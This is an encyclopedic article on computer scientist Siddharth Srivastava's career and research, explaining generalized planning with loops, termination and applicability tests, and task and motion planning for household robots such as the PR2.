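# Siddharth Srivastava: from a planning PhD at UMass Amherst to the AAIR lab at Arizona State University

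## Siddharth Srivastava's career and the field of AI planning

Siddharth Srivastava is a computer scientist at Arizona State University (ASU), where he directs the Autonomous Agents and Intelligent Robots (AAIR) Lab. He works on automated planning, the part of artificial intelligence (AI) concerned with how a machine can choose a sequence of actions to reach a goal. His stated aim, in Arizona State University's *Siddharth Srivastava*, is to develop assistive robots and software agents that adapt, act safely and are easy to interact with. He told the student newspaper The State Press, in *ASU's AAIR Lab increases autonomous robot reasoning* (2026), that the lab wants AI systems to reuse knowledge across tasks instead of learning each task separately. His work also extends beyond robots; the recent papers ASU lists for him include one from 2025 on automatically evaluating large language models,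 the systems behind chatbots, on reasoning tasks.

### Education, posts and service

Srivastava won a Best Final Year Thesis Award at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Kanpur. UR-RAD's *Speakers*, a set of biographies for a robotics event, lists the award without a year, degree or thesis title.

Srivastava earned his PhD in computer science at the University of Massachusetts (UMass) Amherst. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's entry for him dates the degree to 2010 and lists Neil Immerman and Shlomo Zilberstein as his advisors. The three published *Learning Generalized Plans Using Abstract Counting* in 2008. His thesis, on plans that work for any number of objects, won an Outstanding Dissertation award from his department.

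Srivastava then held two posts in Berkeley, California. According to Coursera's *Siddharth Srivastava, Ph.D*, he was first a postdoctoral researcher in a University of California group known as RUGS, then a Staff Scientist at United Technologies Research Center, the research arm of an American aerospace and building-equipment company. The profile gives no years for either post. *Qualitative Numeric Planning*, by Srivastava, Zilberstein and colleagues, still gave a UMass address for him in August 2011, but this is weak evidence for when he moved, because authors submit conference papers months before they appear. Robohub's *Human insights inspire solutions for household robots* is firmer evidence, as it introduced him as a scientist at United Technologies on February 5, 2015. The postdoc therefore fell between the end of his doctorate and early 2015, but neither Coursera nor Robohub dates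 his move from the university to the company.

Srivastava then moved to Arizona State University (ASU), whose *Newly-hired faculty* lists him as an assistant professor who joined its engineering schools in the 2017–2018 academic year. The list gives no months, so the end date of his United Technologies post is also approximate. He was still an assistant professor in August 2020, when ASU's *AI and the science of abstraction* (2020) reported his CAREER award, a National Science Foundation grant for early-career faculty. An ASU article by Kelly DeVos, *Dirty, dull or dangerous* (2024), described him as an associate professor on August 29, 2024, so he was promoted between those two dates.

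Two ASU pages still listed Srivastava as an associate professor in May 2026, including the staff entry *Siddharth Srivastava*, which Ryan (2020) first posted for his school. The State Press had called him "a professor" in February, but American newspapers often use that word for faculty of any rank, and the university is the better authority on its own appointments.

Alongside these posts, Srivastava has done a good deal of organizing for his field. He and J. Benton of NASA were the conference chairs of the 2019 International Conference on Automated Planning and Scheduling (ICAPS), the field's main meeting, held in Berkeley from July 11 to 15. ICAPS (2019) describes it as the "premier conference on enabling smart decision-making in autonomous systems". Srivastava and Benton edited the proceedings with the three program chairs, according to the dblp bibliography entry *29th ICAPS 2019*.

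He later helped choose the winners of the ICAPS awards, which go to outstanding dissertations and to influential papers at least ten years old. Srivastava sat on the awards committee in 2023 and chaired it in 2024; Zilberstein, his former advisor, had chaired it in 2022. Srivastava has also been an associate editor of the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research. His undated UR-RAD biography mentions the editorship in the present tense but gives no starting year.

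### How a planner works

Planning research starts with a simple model of the world. A *state* is a complete description of the world at one moment. An *action* is something the agent can do. It has preconditions, the facts that must hold beforehand, and effects, the facts it changes. A *goal* is a condition that the final state must meet. A *planner* is a program that takes a starting state, a set of actions and a goal, and looks for a *plan*, a sequence of actions that gets from the start to the goal.

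In *classical planning*, the planner knows the starting state completely and every action has exactly one outcome. Such a problem has a finite set of states S, a starting state s₀, a set of goal states G within S, a set of actions A, and a function f, where f(s, a) is the state that results from doing action a in state s. A plan is a list of actions a₁, a₂, …, aₙ. Doing them in order produces the states s₁ = f(s₀, a₁), s₂ = f(s₁, a₂) and so on. The plan is correct if each action's preconditions hold in the state where it is done and the last state, sₙ, is in G.

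In a simple example, block A sits on B, B sits on C, and C sits on a table. The goal is to have all three blocks directly on the table. Each action moves one block to the table or onto another block. Its preconditions are that nothing sits on the block being moved or, if the destination is a block, on the destination.

At the start, only A has nothing on it. No other block is free to receive it, so it can only go on the table. Moving it there deletes the fact "A is on B" and adds the facts "A is on the table" and "nothing is on B". The planner can now put A back on B, put B on A, or put B on the table. The third option reaches the goal, since C was already on the table. The plan therefore has two moves, A to the table and then B to the table.

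The task is simple, but the number of possible arrangements grows quickly as blocks are added. Three blocks can be arranged in 13 ways: one with every block on the table, six with two blocks stacked and the third apart, and six with all three in a tower. Five blocks can be arranged in 501 ways, and ten in 58,941,091. The number of legal moves at each step also grows. Suppose a planner has almost finished unstacking a ten-block tower, with eight blocks separately on the table and one stack of two left. It has 73 legal moves, and only one completes the task. A planner that tried moves blindly would spend nearly all its time on moves that don't bring it closer to the goal.

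Practical planners use a *heuristic*, an estimate of how far a state is from the goal, to decide where to look first. For the tower, a good heuristic is the number of blocks not yet on the table. Moving A to the table lowers it from 2 to 1. At the second step, putting B on the table lowers it to 0, putting B on A leaves it at 1, and putting A back on B raises it to 2. A planner that always picks the move with the lowest number reaches the goal in two steps.

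Programs derive that estimate automatically from the description of the problem, according to *Searching with probes*, a 2011 paper about one such planner. By then, this had been the mainstream approach for more than a decade, and the leading planners could solve problems with hundreds of actions and variables in a few seconds.

Much of the field's theory concerns how to make these estimates better. The papers that won the ICAPS influential paper award in 2023 and 2024, while Srivastava was on the awards committee, were both on this subject. The 2023 winner, by Michael Katz and Carmel Domshlak, dealt with adding several estimates together. In the tower, one estimate could track only block A and another only block B. Each comes to one move, and their sum, two, is correct because no single move brings down both blocks. In other problems the same action may count towards two estimates, and adding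 them would count its cost twice. A planner cannot guarantee a lowest-cost plan if its estimate is too high. Katz and Domshlak therefore divided the cost of an action among the estimates instead of assigning all of it to one. The 2024 winner, by Florian Pommerening and colleagues, expressed several families of estimates as constraints in a linear program, a standard type of optimization problem, so that a planner could combine them.

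With a good heuristic, a modern planner can easily handle a ten-block tower, but the work still grows with every block, even when the search makes no mistakes. Many planners begin by grounding the problem, which means writing out every concrete action it allows. If an action moves a particular block from one particular place to another, n blocks give n²(n − 1) actions. That is 18 actions for three blocks, 900 for ten and 990,000 for a hundred, although the plan for a hundred blocks has only 99 moves. Grounding is enough of a burden that ICAPS chose Augusto Blaas Correa's dissertation on planning without it as one of the two best in 2025.

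The planner also has to repeat this work for each new tower. Its plan for three blocks mentions A and B by name, so it doesn't help when a fourth block, D, is added under C. But a person who has taken apart one or two towers notices that a single rule, as short for a thousand blocks as for three, works for all of them. The rule is to take a block that sits on another block and has nothing on top of it, put it on the table, and repeat until no block sits on another.

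A plan of this sort, often with loops and branches, is a *generalized plan*. Srivastava and colleagues argued for such plans in 2008 because planning takes a lot of computation and many problems resemble one another, so reusing a solution saves work. In 2010, Srivastava, Immerman and Zilberstein called constructing plans that handle many problem instances a "longstanding open problem in AI" in *A new representation and associated algorithms for generalized planning*.

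### Planning for a household robot

Blocks on a table are a convenient case because the planner has complete information and nothing unexpected happens. Homes are less predictable. Srivastava's examples in the 2020 article from Arizona State University include a laundry robot that finds a cat asleep in the dirty clothes. The robot could ask a person what to do, but a robot that asks every time is not much use, and there may be nobody to answer. He wants it to work out the next step for itself and ask people only when it must.

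Such a robot needs *abstraction*, a description that leaves out detail so that a planner can treat many different situations as one. A request for a cup of tea is an abstraction because it leaves out where the tea is, how to make it and where to bring it. Srivastava points out that carrying out the request involves thousands of decisions about planning and movement, in a house where children may be running about or the power may fail. A planner that had to consider all of this at once would face the block-counting problem on a far larger scale. With an abstraction, the planner can first choose a few large steps, such as finding a cup and boiling water, and then work out the movements.

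Leaving out details can make an action's outcome uncertain. Suppose the laundry robot describes a pile of clothes only as "some left" or "none left". This description is useful for a general plan because it fits a pile of any size. But when the robot takes one item from a pile with "some left", the description does not determine whether any clothes remain. The action has one definite outcome in the real world but two possible outcomes in the abstract one, and a plan that relies on the abstraction has to handle both. The choice of which details to drop matters a great deal, and the right choice for laundry may be useless for making tea.

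The robot may also be unable to see the details. *Partial observability* means that an agent must act without seeing the full state of the world. Robohub gave the example of laundry, where the sensors and grippers of the time were not good enough for a robot to tell exactly how many pieces of clothing were in a pile. Nobody can write a classical plan with one pick-up action per garment without knowing the number of garments. The robot needs a plan that includes looking, for example by checking the pile after each grasp and continuing while anything remains.

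So far the planner's designer has been able to write down the actions and what they do. But to the person who buys the robot, it is a *black-box system*, meaning that an observer can see its inputs and outputs but not its internal workings. The owner can ask for tea and watch what the robot does, but cannot read its program to find out whether it will manage when the kettle is empty or the cup is in another room. Preconditions and effects can also describe what the robot can do. For example, they can state the conditions under which it can bring tea, and that the cup will be on the table afterwards. But the owner has to discover those conditions from the robot's behavior.

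## Doctoral work at UMass Amherst: plans that work for any number of objects

Srivastava's thesis was about how a program could find a rule like the one for unstacking any tower of blocks, and how to tell beforehand whether the rule will work. *Foundations and Applications of Generalized Planning*, a short summary of the thesis, starts from the fact that the number of things a robot will have to handle is rarely known in advance. For example, there is no way to know how many interesting rocks a rover will find on another planet.

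A *generalized planning problem* has a possibly infinite set of starting states, with different numbers of objects. The task is to compute one plan that reaches the goal from as many of them as possible. For example, a robot tidying a room full of clothes and shoes would pick up an object, sense what it is, put it in the right box, and repeat until nothing is left.

His advisors, Immerman and Zilberstein, co-wrote the main papers with him, so it is hard to credit a particular idea to one of the three, but the work draws on both advisors' fields. Immerman is a theoretical computer scientist who studies logic and the limits of computation. The thesis describes states and actions in first-order logic with transitive closure, which can express that one block is above another however many blocks lie between them. Zilberstein works on planning for autonomous agents, and had been at the university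 since 1993, according to UMass Amherst's *Zilberstein Receives 2025 ACM/SIGAI Autonomous Agents Research Award for Multi-Agent Planning Research*. The planners that produce the example plans came from his field, as did the question of what makes a plan useful to an agent.

The National Science Foundation supported the research with grant IIS-0915071. Grantome, a database of research grants, lists it as a $503,519 grant lasting from September 2009 to August 2013, well after the thesis was finished.

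### Why no method can handle every plan

A plan with loops and branches is in effect a computer program, and some programs never stop. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can solve the *halting problem*, which is to decide correctly, for every program and input, whether the program will stop. It follows that no method can compute an applicability condition, a test of whether a plan will reach its goal from a given start, for every generalized plan. If such a method existed, we could solve the halting problem by writing any program as a generalized plan whose goal is to reach the last line, then using the condition to check whether the program ever gets there.

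It is easier to tell whether a plan will end when a problem has only finitely many possible states. A program can simulate the plan and record the states it passes through. If the same state comes up twice at the same point in the plan, the plan will run forever. But the simulation can take as long as the plan itself, and its result applies to only one starting state. Srivastava wanted a quick test because even a small plan with a loop can behave very differently on similar problems. It may reach the goal efficiently in one problem but go through almost every possible state of another without reaching the goal.

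In their 2010 journal paper, Srivastava and colleagues judged a generalized plan's usefulness by its test and by four other criteria: the computation needed to find the plan, the computation needed to turn it into concrete steps for a particular problem, the quality of those steps, and the share of problems the plan solves. They called that share the *domain coverage* and defined it as the limit of Sₙ/Tₙ as n grows, where Tₙ is the number of solvable problems with n objects and Sₙ is the number that the plan solves. These aims conflict. An ordinary planner has the widest coverage but needs the most computation for each new problem, while a finished plan for a single tower needs the least computation but has the narrowest coverage.

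### From one example to a loop

The group's program, Aranda-Learn, is named after an Australian people whose number system uses a similar abstraction. The program takes as input an ordinary plan for one example. Suppose a truck that holds one crate has to take five crates from a dock to a shop. The plan consists of five trips, each for a particular crate.

The program first replaces the names with descriptions. "Load crate 1" becomes "choose any crate at the dock and load it".

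Next it replays the plan on an abstract state, using *canonical abstraction*, a technique from the program-analysis system TVLA. Each object has a *role*, the set of properties it has by itself, such as being a crate and being at the dock. The technique merges all objects with the same role into a single element that stands for one or more objects. With *a* properties there are at most 2ᵃ roles, so the description stays small however many crates there are.

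Merging objects makes some facts uncertain. If all the blocks in the middle of a tower merge, the top block sits on one of them but not on the others. Canonical abstraction therefore uses three truth values: 1 for true, 0 for false and ½ for "perhaps". Taking a crate from "one or more" also has two possible outcomes, as with the laundry pile. The program follows the outcome that matches the example and records the other as a case the plan does not yet handle.

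For the five crates, the replay goes as follows:

| Trips made | Actual crates at dock and shop | Abstract state |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 and 0 | one or more at the dock, none at the shop |
| 1 | 4 and 1 | one or more at the dock, exactly one at the shop |
| 2 | 3 and 2 | one or more at the dock, one or more at the shop |
| 3 | 2 and 3 | one or more at the dock, one or more at the shop |
| 4 | 1 and 4 | one or more at the dock, one or more at the shop |
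| 5 | 0 and 5 | none at the dock, one or more at the shop |

The abstract state is the same after the second and third trips, so the truck can repeat the actions it took between them. The program therefore proposes a loop: choose a crate, load it, drive to the shop, unload, and drive back. The first two trips and the last one stay outside the loop because their abstract states differ, so the resulting plan works for three or more crates.

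But a recurring state does not prove that a loop is useful. A truck that drives to the shop and back without a crate also returns to the same abstract state, and could repeat the trip forever.

### Checking the loop with counters

To rule out such loops, the program translates the plan into an *abacus program*, a simple model of computation that uses only counters. One operation adds one to a counter. The other subtracts one from a counter, or takes a different branch if the counter is zero. Abacus programs can carry out any computation, so the halting problem applies to them as well, but simple loops are easy to analyze.

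Each role gets a counter. One trip by the truck lowers the dock's counter by one and raises the shop's by one. If R⁰ is the list of counter values at the start and Δ the change in one pass of the loop, the values after ℓ passes are

R^ℓ = R⁰ + ℓΔ.

If the dock starts with D crates, D − ℓ are left after ℓ trips. The loop ends when none are left, after D trips. If the truck drives back and forth empty, Δ is zero, so the program discards the loop.

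Longer loops may test several counters in each pass, and the plan stays in the loop only if every test has the right result. Srivastava, Immerman and Zilberstein, in *Computing Applicability Conditions for Plans with Loops*, showed that it is enough to check the first and last passes. Every pass changes the counters by the same amount, so a test that has the right result in both also has it in every pass between them. If LoopIneq(R) means that all the tests come out right in a pass starting with values R, and F is the desired final list, the condition for ℓ complete passes is

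LoopIneq(R⁰) and LoopIneq(R^(ℓ−1)) and F = R^ℓ.

Computing it takes time proportional to the number of actions in the loop, regardless of the number of objects. For a plan with several loops in a row, the program works backwards from the goal, using the values each loop needs at its start as the target for the loop before it. This produces a condition on the starting state, which the program outputs with the plan.

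### The striped tower

Srivastava gave a harder example in *Using Abstraction for Generalized Planning*, a 2007 paper for the ICAPS doctoral consortium. A tower has an unknown number of red blocks at the bottom and an unknown number of blue blocks above them. The goal is a tower of alternating colors, with red at the bottom and blue on top.

The plan has three loops. The first moves the blue blocks to the table one at a time, and the second does the same with the red blocks above the bottom one. The third puts a blue block on the tower, then a red one, and repeats.

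If there are five blocks of each color, the first two loops leave one red block standing and five blue and four red blocks on the table. Each pass of the third loop uses one block of each color, so after four passes only a blue block is left, and it goes on top.

With five blue blocks and three red ones, only two red blocks are on the table when the restacking begins. Two passes use them up and leave three blue blocks. One can go on top of the tower, but the other two cannot be placed.

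The same counting works for B blue and R red blocks. After k passes, B − k blue and R − 1 − k red blocks are left on the table. The plan needs exactly one blue block and no red blocks left, so B − k = 1 and R − 1 − k = 0, which gives B = R. The algorithm derived this condition and found that the plan needs at least four blocks of each color; it had already found other plans for smaller towers. A robot can therefore reject the tower of five and three by counting the blocks before it moves any.

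The minimum of four, like the minimum of three crates for the truck, comes from the moves outside the loops. In the 2010 version of the plan, the number of blocks of each color is 4 + m, where m is the number of times the loop for unstacking red blocks runs. Since m cannot be negative, there must be at least four.

### What the experiments found

In 2007 Srivastava had only a partial implementation. By 2010 Srivastava and colleagues had a prototype in Python, which they ran on a computer with a 1.6 GHz processor. These were the results:

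| Task | When the plan applies | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver crates with one truck | 3 or more crates | 70.1 |
| Deliver monitors and servers in pairs with two trucks | equal numbers, 2 or more of each | 88.7 |
| Build the striped tower | equal numbers, 4 or more of each color | 67.1 |
| Handle blocks whose colors a sensor must detect | 4 or more blocks, but with no guarantee | 17.6 |
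| Walk around four corridors | 6 or more segments in each corridor | 34.2 |
| Visit every cell of a grid with 5 rows | 3 or more columns | 36.2 |
| Visit every cell of a grid with 7 rows | 3 or more columns | 48.7 |
| Reach the corner of a grid | 2 by 3 cells or larger | 7.0 |

Replaying the example took nearly all of this time. For the striped tower, it took 65 of the 67 seconds, while computing the condition took 0.02 seconds. These times do not include finding the example plan. A minute is a long time to spend on a dozen blocks, but the program has to spend it only once, and the plan then works for any tower above the minimum size.

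All the plans used as few actions as possible except the one with two trucks. It took 11 actions for each pair of machines, while one truck alone would have needed 9. The example plan used both trucks, and the program generalizes the strategy it receives without searching for a better one. The deliveries do finish sooner with two trucks, though.

The example also has to be large enough for an abstract state to recur, which in most of the tests took about five objects in each merged group. Aranda-Learn accepted the first loop that passed its checks, even if a later one would have covered more problems, and it could not nest loops. The task with the color sensor fell outside the class for which the method gives exact conditions, so the condition there was necessary but not sufficient for success.

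The thesis added a second algorithm to fill gaps in a plan's coverage. It picks a small problem that the current plan may not solve, gives it to a classical planner, generalizes the solution and merges it into the plan. It then repeats this with another unsolved problem. Srivastava also used these methods to produce small algorithms, including ones for sorting a list and reversing a linked list.

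The 2010 ICAPS paper tested only the last step, computing conditions for existing plans. Srivastava and colleagues ran this step on ten plans, and it never took longer than 0.06 seconds. In one task, the robot starts somewhere in a rectangular grid, goes to the northeast corner, and then tries to reach the southwest corner by repeatedly stepping one cell west and one south. The program correctly computed that this plan works only if the grid is square.

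Another test used a plan from KPLANNER, an earlier system by Hector Levesque that also found plans with loops. The plan has to bring a counter to 2k − 1 for any input k. KPLANNER could check it only for a range of values that the user chose. The new method showed that the loop runs k − 1 times and that the plan works for every k ≥ 1. This was the main advance over earlier systems, which found useful loops but could seldom guarantee when they would work.

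The paper won the Best Paper Award at the conference (ICAPS, 2010), which had received 113 submissions (AAAI, 2020). Coursera lists both this prize and the department's Outstanding Dissertation award as recognition of Srivastava's dissertation work.

### Loops with more than one route

The ICAPS paper also handled more complex loops. In a harder version of the two-truck task, the first truck leaves a server at a junction for the second to collect. If the server disappears first, the second truck has to fetch another. Some servers are also too heavy to load without a forklift. These possibilities create eight routes through the loop, four of which use an extra server. The program found that the number of servers must equal the number of monitors plus the number of servers lost. Nobody can predict the losses, but the owner can calculate how many spares a given number of losses would require.

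The method handles several routes only if they are *monotone*, meaning that all the routes that change a given counter change it in the same direction. One can then work out how low each counter can fall.

Even so, the order of the routes can matter. Suppose a counter starts at 1, one route adds 5, and another subtracts 4 and then adds 5. Both routes raise the counter overall, but the plan cannot take the second route first because the counter would go below zero. In such cases the computed condition still guarantees success, but it may exclude some starting points from which the plan would also work.

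Srivastava, Immerman and Zilberstein (2012), in *Applicability Conditions for Plans with Loops*, proved that they could not simply drop the monotone requirement. They showed how to rewrite any abacus program as one loop with several routes. The new program has an extra counter for each point in the old one, set to one for the current point and zero for the rest. On each pass, the program finds the counter set to one, carries out the operation for that point, and sets the counter for the next point. These extra counters go both up and down, so the routes are not monotone. A method that could handle every such loop would therefore solve the halting problem.

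For monotone loops without chance events, the 2012 paper gives an algorithm that calculates how many times the plan will take each route from a given start. The plan never returns to a route after leaving it, so the algorithm deals with each route only once. Its running time depends on the number of routes and tests, not the number of objects, although the number of routes can grow exponentially. The program reported failure on non-monotone loops and on loops whose routes did not all pass through a common point. Srivastava and colleagues knew of no useful class of loops between the monotone ones they could solve and the general case, which nobody can solve.

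Srivastava returned to the problem at Arizona State University. *Hierarchical Decompositions and Termination Analysis for Generalized Planning* (Srivastava, 2022), published in the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research in 2023, presents GenSieve, a termination test for loops of any structure, including nested loops. It builds on Sieve, a test from his 2011 work on qualitative numeric planning, in which actions raise or lower a quantity by an unknown amount.

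Sieve looks for a counter that some step in the loop lowers and no step raises. This rule can be too strict when the amounts are known. If each pass of a loop adds 1 to a counter once and subtracts 1 from it twice, the counter falls by 1 per pass, so the loop must end. Sieve cannot prove this because one of the steps raises the counter. The strict rule is justified when the amounts are unknown, since one large increase could outweigh two small decreases.

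GenSieve uses the net change along a whole path instead. It removes one point from a group of connected loops, which breaks some of the loops and leaves smaller groups. It repeats this until no loops remain. Then it works outward from the innermost loops, treating each smaller group as a single point in the loop around it. If every path that could repeat forever lowers some counter that no other such path raises, the plan must stop, because no counter can go below zero. Otherwise, GenSieve looks for steps that can happen only a limited number of times, removes them and tries again.

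GenSieve returns either "terminating" or "unknown". A "terminating" result is always correct, but a plan labeled "unknown" may still terminate. GenSieve checks whether a plan stops from every starting state but, unlike the earlier method, does not compute the conditions under which the plan reaches its goal.

Srivastava reported GenSieve's results on randomly generated plans with 4 to 10 control states, the points at which a plan decides what to do next. GenSieve took 1.2 to 2 seconds to prove that each plan stops, while Sieve failed on all of them. But he chose these plans to illustrate the difference between the tests, so they do not show how often GenSieve succeeds on plans in general. The result can depend on which points GenSieve removes. For one plan with six control states, one choice gave "terminating" and another gave "unknown". A "terminating" answer is a proof whichever points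 GenSieve removed, so a user who gets "unknown" can run it again with a different choice.

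## Berkeley: robot planning with Stuart Russell and industry research at United Technologies

In Srivastava's thesis, a truck could always load a crate that was at the same dock, and the plan didn't need to describe how. At Berkeley he began working with a real robot, whose arm might have no clear path to the object it had to pick up.

Srivastava joined the group of Stuart Russell, a co-author of a widely used AI textbook. The group was already interested in worlds with an unknown number of objects. For example, *Gibbs Sampling in Open-Universe Stochastic Languages* (Arora, de Salvo Braz and colleagues, 2012) sped up calculations in BLOG, a probabilistic language for describing such worlds. He worked on this subject with Russell, and on robot planning with Russell and the Berkeley roboticist Pieter Abbeel. A National Science Foundation grant supported the robot work.

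### Why a correct plan can fail

*Task and motion planning* means choosing a robot's high-level steps together with the physical movements that carry them out. Good programs already existed for each half. A task planner is a classical planner that produces steps such as "pick up the can". A motion planner finds the movement for one step. Given the set C of poses the robot can take, a test f of whether a pose collides with anything, a starting pose p₀ and a final pose pₜ, it looks for a continuous, collision-free path through C from p₀ to pₜ.

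The simplest way to combine task and motion planning is to run the task planner first and pass each step to the motion planner. But the usual description of "pick up" requires little more than an empty gripper. If another object blocks the arm, that description doesn't include the obstruction, so running the task planner again produces the same plan.

Describing all the geometry to the task planner doesn't work, because the planner needs a finite list of options and poses vary continuously. In *Combined Task and Motion Planning Through an Extensible Planner-Independent Interface Layer* (2014), Srivastava, Fang and colleagues estimated how large the description would be if positions were rounded to a grid. A flat world with five objects and ten points along each axis would need close to 50,000 facts about which objects block which paths. For one arm and the base of their robot, the number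 was about 10¹¹.

They instead gave the task planner names for poses, without coordinates. The name gp_can, for example, stands for "a pose from which the gripper can grasp the can". The task planner can use this name in a plan, and a third program, the interface, finds the coordinates later.

### From a blocked arm to a new plan

Suppose the robot has to pick up a can that stands behind a jar. The action has five preconditions:

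- The gripper is empty.
- The robot is at its starting pose.
- gp_can is a grasping pose for the can.
- A path leads from the starting pose to gp_can.
- No object obstructs that path.

The task planner cannot check the last condition, so it starts with the default assumption that nothing is in the way. Its first plan is to move to gp_can and pick up the can.

The interface now searches for coordinates for gp_can. It samples base positions for the robot in a ring around the can, combines them with hand positions that give a stable grip on that type of object, and calls the motion planner for each combination. In a longer plan, a pose that suits one step may make the next step impossible, so the interface can also go back and change earlier choices.

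With the jar in the way, every combination fails. The interface then picks one and finds a path while ignoring collisions with movable objects. This path runs into the jar, so the interface adds to the task planner's description that the jar obstructs the path to the can.

The task planner runs again with this fact. In its description, an object the robot has picked up no longer obstructs anything, so the new plan is to pick up the jar, put it somewhere else and then pick up the can. The interface looks for coordinates for these steps too, and may find another object in front of the jar.

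Some failures leave the task planner with no solution, such as when the path runs into the table, which the robot cannot pick up. The interface then tries other combinations until it finds one where the robot can move the obstacle. After a set number of attempts, it deletes the facts it has added, samples new poses and starts again.

The two planners exchange only facts and poses through the interface, so a user can replace either with a better one. Most earlier systems needed specially designed planners or made little use of the task plan. According to the AAIR Lab, a 2009 system by Cambon and colleagues used only the plan's length, as one input to the estimate that guided the search for movements.

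Srivastava and colleagues also proved that their method finds a solution, if one exists with the poses it can sample, under three conditions. The motion planner must always finish, the robot must never be able to reach a state from which the goal is impossible, and no action may create a new obstruction. Each failure then adds a missing fact about an obstruction, and an obstruction cannot return once an action has removed it, so the updates must end. Many household tasks break the third condition, since a jar that the robot moves out of the way may block something else.

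### Results with the PR2

The team tested the method on a simulated PR2, a two-armed wheeled robot made by Willow Garage. Each row of the results table covers 10 random problems, except the rows for the crowded-table problems, which cover 100 each.

| Task | Solved within 600 seconds | Average time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Take an object from a drawer, obstacle can stay | 100% | 34 |
| Take an object from a drawer, obstacle must move | 100% | 185 |
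| Crowded table, 15 objects | 100% | 32 |
| Crowded table, 20 objects | 94% | 57 |
| Crowded table, 25 objects | 90% | 69 |
| Crowded table, 30 objects | 84% | 77 |
| Crowded table, 35 objects | 67% | 71 |
| Crowded table, 40 objects | 63% | 68 |
| Lay a dinner table, 2 objects | 100% | 63 |
| Lay a dinner table, 4 objects | 100% | 133 |
| Lay a dinner table, 6 objects | 100% | 209 |

The crowded table was the hardest task. The robot had to pick up one target object, and the team let it grasp objects only from the side. The robot had no free area for the objects it moved, so the proof above doesn't apply. The average times for this task must have left out the failures, because with 40 objects, 37% of the problems hit the 600-second limit, and they alone would have raised the average above 220 seconds. Leaving them out makes the fullest tables look easier than they were.

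To set the dinner table, the robot had to bring cups and bowls from another room. A tray was available, but the instructions didn't require the robot to use it. The planner applied a high penalty to each trip between rooms, so its plan used the tray to carry the objects. The task planner initially assumed that any object could sit on any other, and the interface corrected this using the objects' diameters. Even with six objects, the task had more than 3 million reachable states.

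In the first version, the robot often reached across its body to pick up an object on the left with its right hand, because the task planner chose hands arbitrarily. The team added a cost for reaching across and an action for passing an object between hands. The robot then chose its hands more sensibly, though its movements were not guaranteed to be the best.

A real PR2 also laid the table, and the team published a video of it, but the paper gives success rates only for the simulations. The method must be given the objects' locations and a way to grip each type. The percentages therefore measure planning success, and a robot in a real kitchen could still fail by misjudging a cup's position or dropping it.

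### The laundry robot in the news

Coursera's profile of Srivastava mentions international news coverage of his work on task and motion planning for household robots. Articles from the time describe a different PR2 demonstration, in which the robot did laundry. According to Robohub, the demonstration used the method from "Tractability of Planning with Loops", a 2015 paper by Srivastava, Zilberstein, Abhishek Gupta, Abbeel and Russell. The demonstration applied the loops from his doctoral work to washing an unknown number of clothes.

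Reviewed's *This Robot Will Gladly Handle Your Dirty Laundry* reported that the PR2 could put clothes in a basket, take them to the washer, load it, and fold and hang the clean clothes. But the robot could not move clothes from the washer to the dryer, probably because of its poor vision and short reach. McGrath, in *This robot can be programmed to fold your laundry*, added that the robot could not reach the floor or tell a clean crumpled shirt from a dirty one. Abbeel's group had already demonstrated folding, so the headline about folding overstated what the new paper had contributed.

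### Later work on task and motion planning

The paper on the interface has been widely cited. An ASU record lists 351 citations in Scopus, a database of academic papers. The interface's main drawback is that every failure can mean running both planners again, which quickly adds up to a lot of computation on hard problems. Some later systems avoid this by building the high-level description into the search for movements.

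In 2014 it was also hard to compare systems, because the field had no common set of tests. Srivastava and colleagues wrote that they knew of no other approach that had performed as well on such crowded tables without specialized geometric routines. Srivastava later helped create a common set of tests. *Platform-Independent Benchmarks for Task and Motion Planning* (Lagriffoul, Dantam and colleagues, 2018) proposed shared problems and a format that any planner could use.

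Other researchers addressed the assumption that the robot knows where everything is. *Online Replanning in Belief Space for Partially Observable Task and Motion Problems* (Garrett and colleagues, 2019) describes a system for robots that cannot see every object, which was tested in a real kitchen. The system keeps many guesses about where an object might be and replans as the robot learns more. If a box may be hiding the object, the planner can have the robot move the box to see better. In one example, the robot opens a drawer to check whether a can of Spam is inside. An obstacle could block the robot's arm in the 2014 method, and in this system it can also block the robot's view.

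### Objects that nobody has listed

A robot may also meet objects that its designer didn't know about. Srivastava and Russell first worked on this problem with Avi Pfeffer in the 2012 workshop paper *First-Order Models for POMDPs*. A *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP) is a standard model of how an agent can act when it can't fully observe the state of the world. The agent assigns a probability to each possible state, updates these probabilities after each observation, and then chooses the actions with the highest expected reward.

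Usually the designer lists all the objects in advance. If the robot sees a cup not on the list, the model has no action for picking it up. A model could instead cover every cup that might exist, but then the robot might plan to pick up a cup it has never detected.

In *First-Order Open-Universe POMDPs* (2014), Srivastava, Russell and colleagues extended a probabilistic programming language to describe such problems. Their definitions produce POMDPs that provably match what the agent can sense and do. This lets a robot see a new object and pick it up, a problem that earlier methods could neither represent nor solve. To find a plan, they adapted point-based value iteration, which calculates good actions for only a sample of the agent's possible beliefs because there are infinitely many.

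*Integrating Human-Provided Information Into Belief State Representation Using Dynamic Factorization* (2018) still assumed for simplicity that the outcome of every action is certain. In *Tru-POMDP*, Tang, He and colleagues (2025) used large language models to suggest what might be in a home and where, and a POMDP planner to choose actions based on these suggestions. Language models can supply general knowledge about homes, so the designer doesn't have to write all of it down.

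### Industry research at United Technologies

When Srivastava joined United Technologies Research Center (UTRC), the company wanted autonomous machines for its own products. Its research on intelligent mobile robots had started with unmanned helicopters for Sikorsky, then a United Technologies business, and was expanding to other aerospace and commercial uses, according to the announcement of a talk by UTRC's Andrzej Banaszuk (Georgia Tech, 2015).

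His co-author at UTRC's Berkeley office was Alessandro Pinto. *Hierarchical Multi-Objective Planning For Autonomous Vehicles* (Speranzon, 2014) lists Pinto as a contributor to the company's work on planning missions and responding when something goes wrong. Pinto's talk that year, *A short list of skills needed to build autonomous systems* (Pinto, 2014), described a trend toward safety-critical autonomous systems. These talks explain what UTRC wanted from planning research in general, but they don't mention Srivastava's duties.

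UTRC funded *Metaphysics of Planning Domain Descriptions* (Srivastava, Russell and Pinto, 2016), which examines when a simplified description of a problem is faithful to the real problem. An unmanned helicopter's plan could fail in flight if it is correct only in the simplified description.

### When a simplified description is faithful

Srivastava and colleagues first criticize the blocks world, the usual description of block towers. In it, a robot can pick up a block whenever its gripper is empty and nothing sits on the block, but a real arm also needs a clear path. They joke that the description would be accurate only for a robot with a magnetic or suction gripper that was infinitely tall or hung from an infinitely high ceiling.

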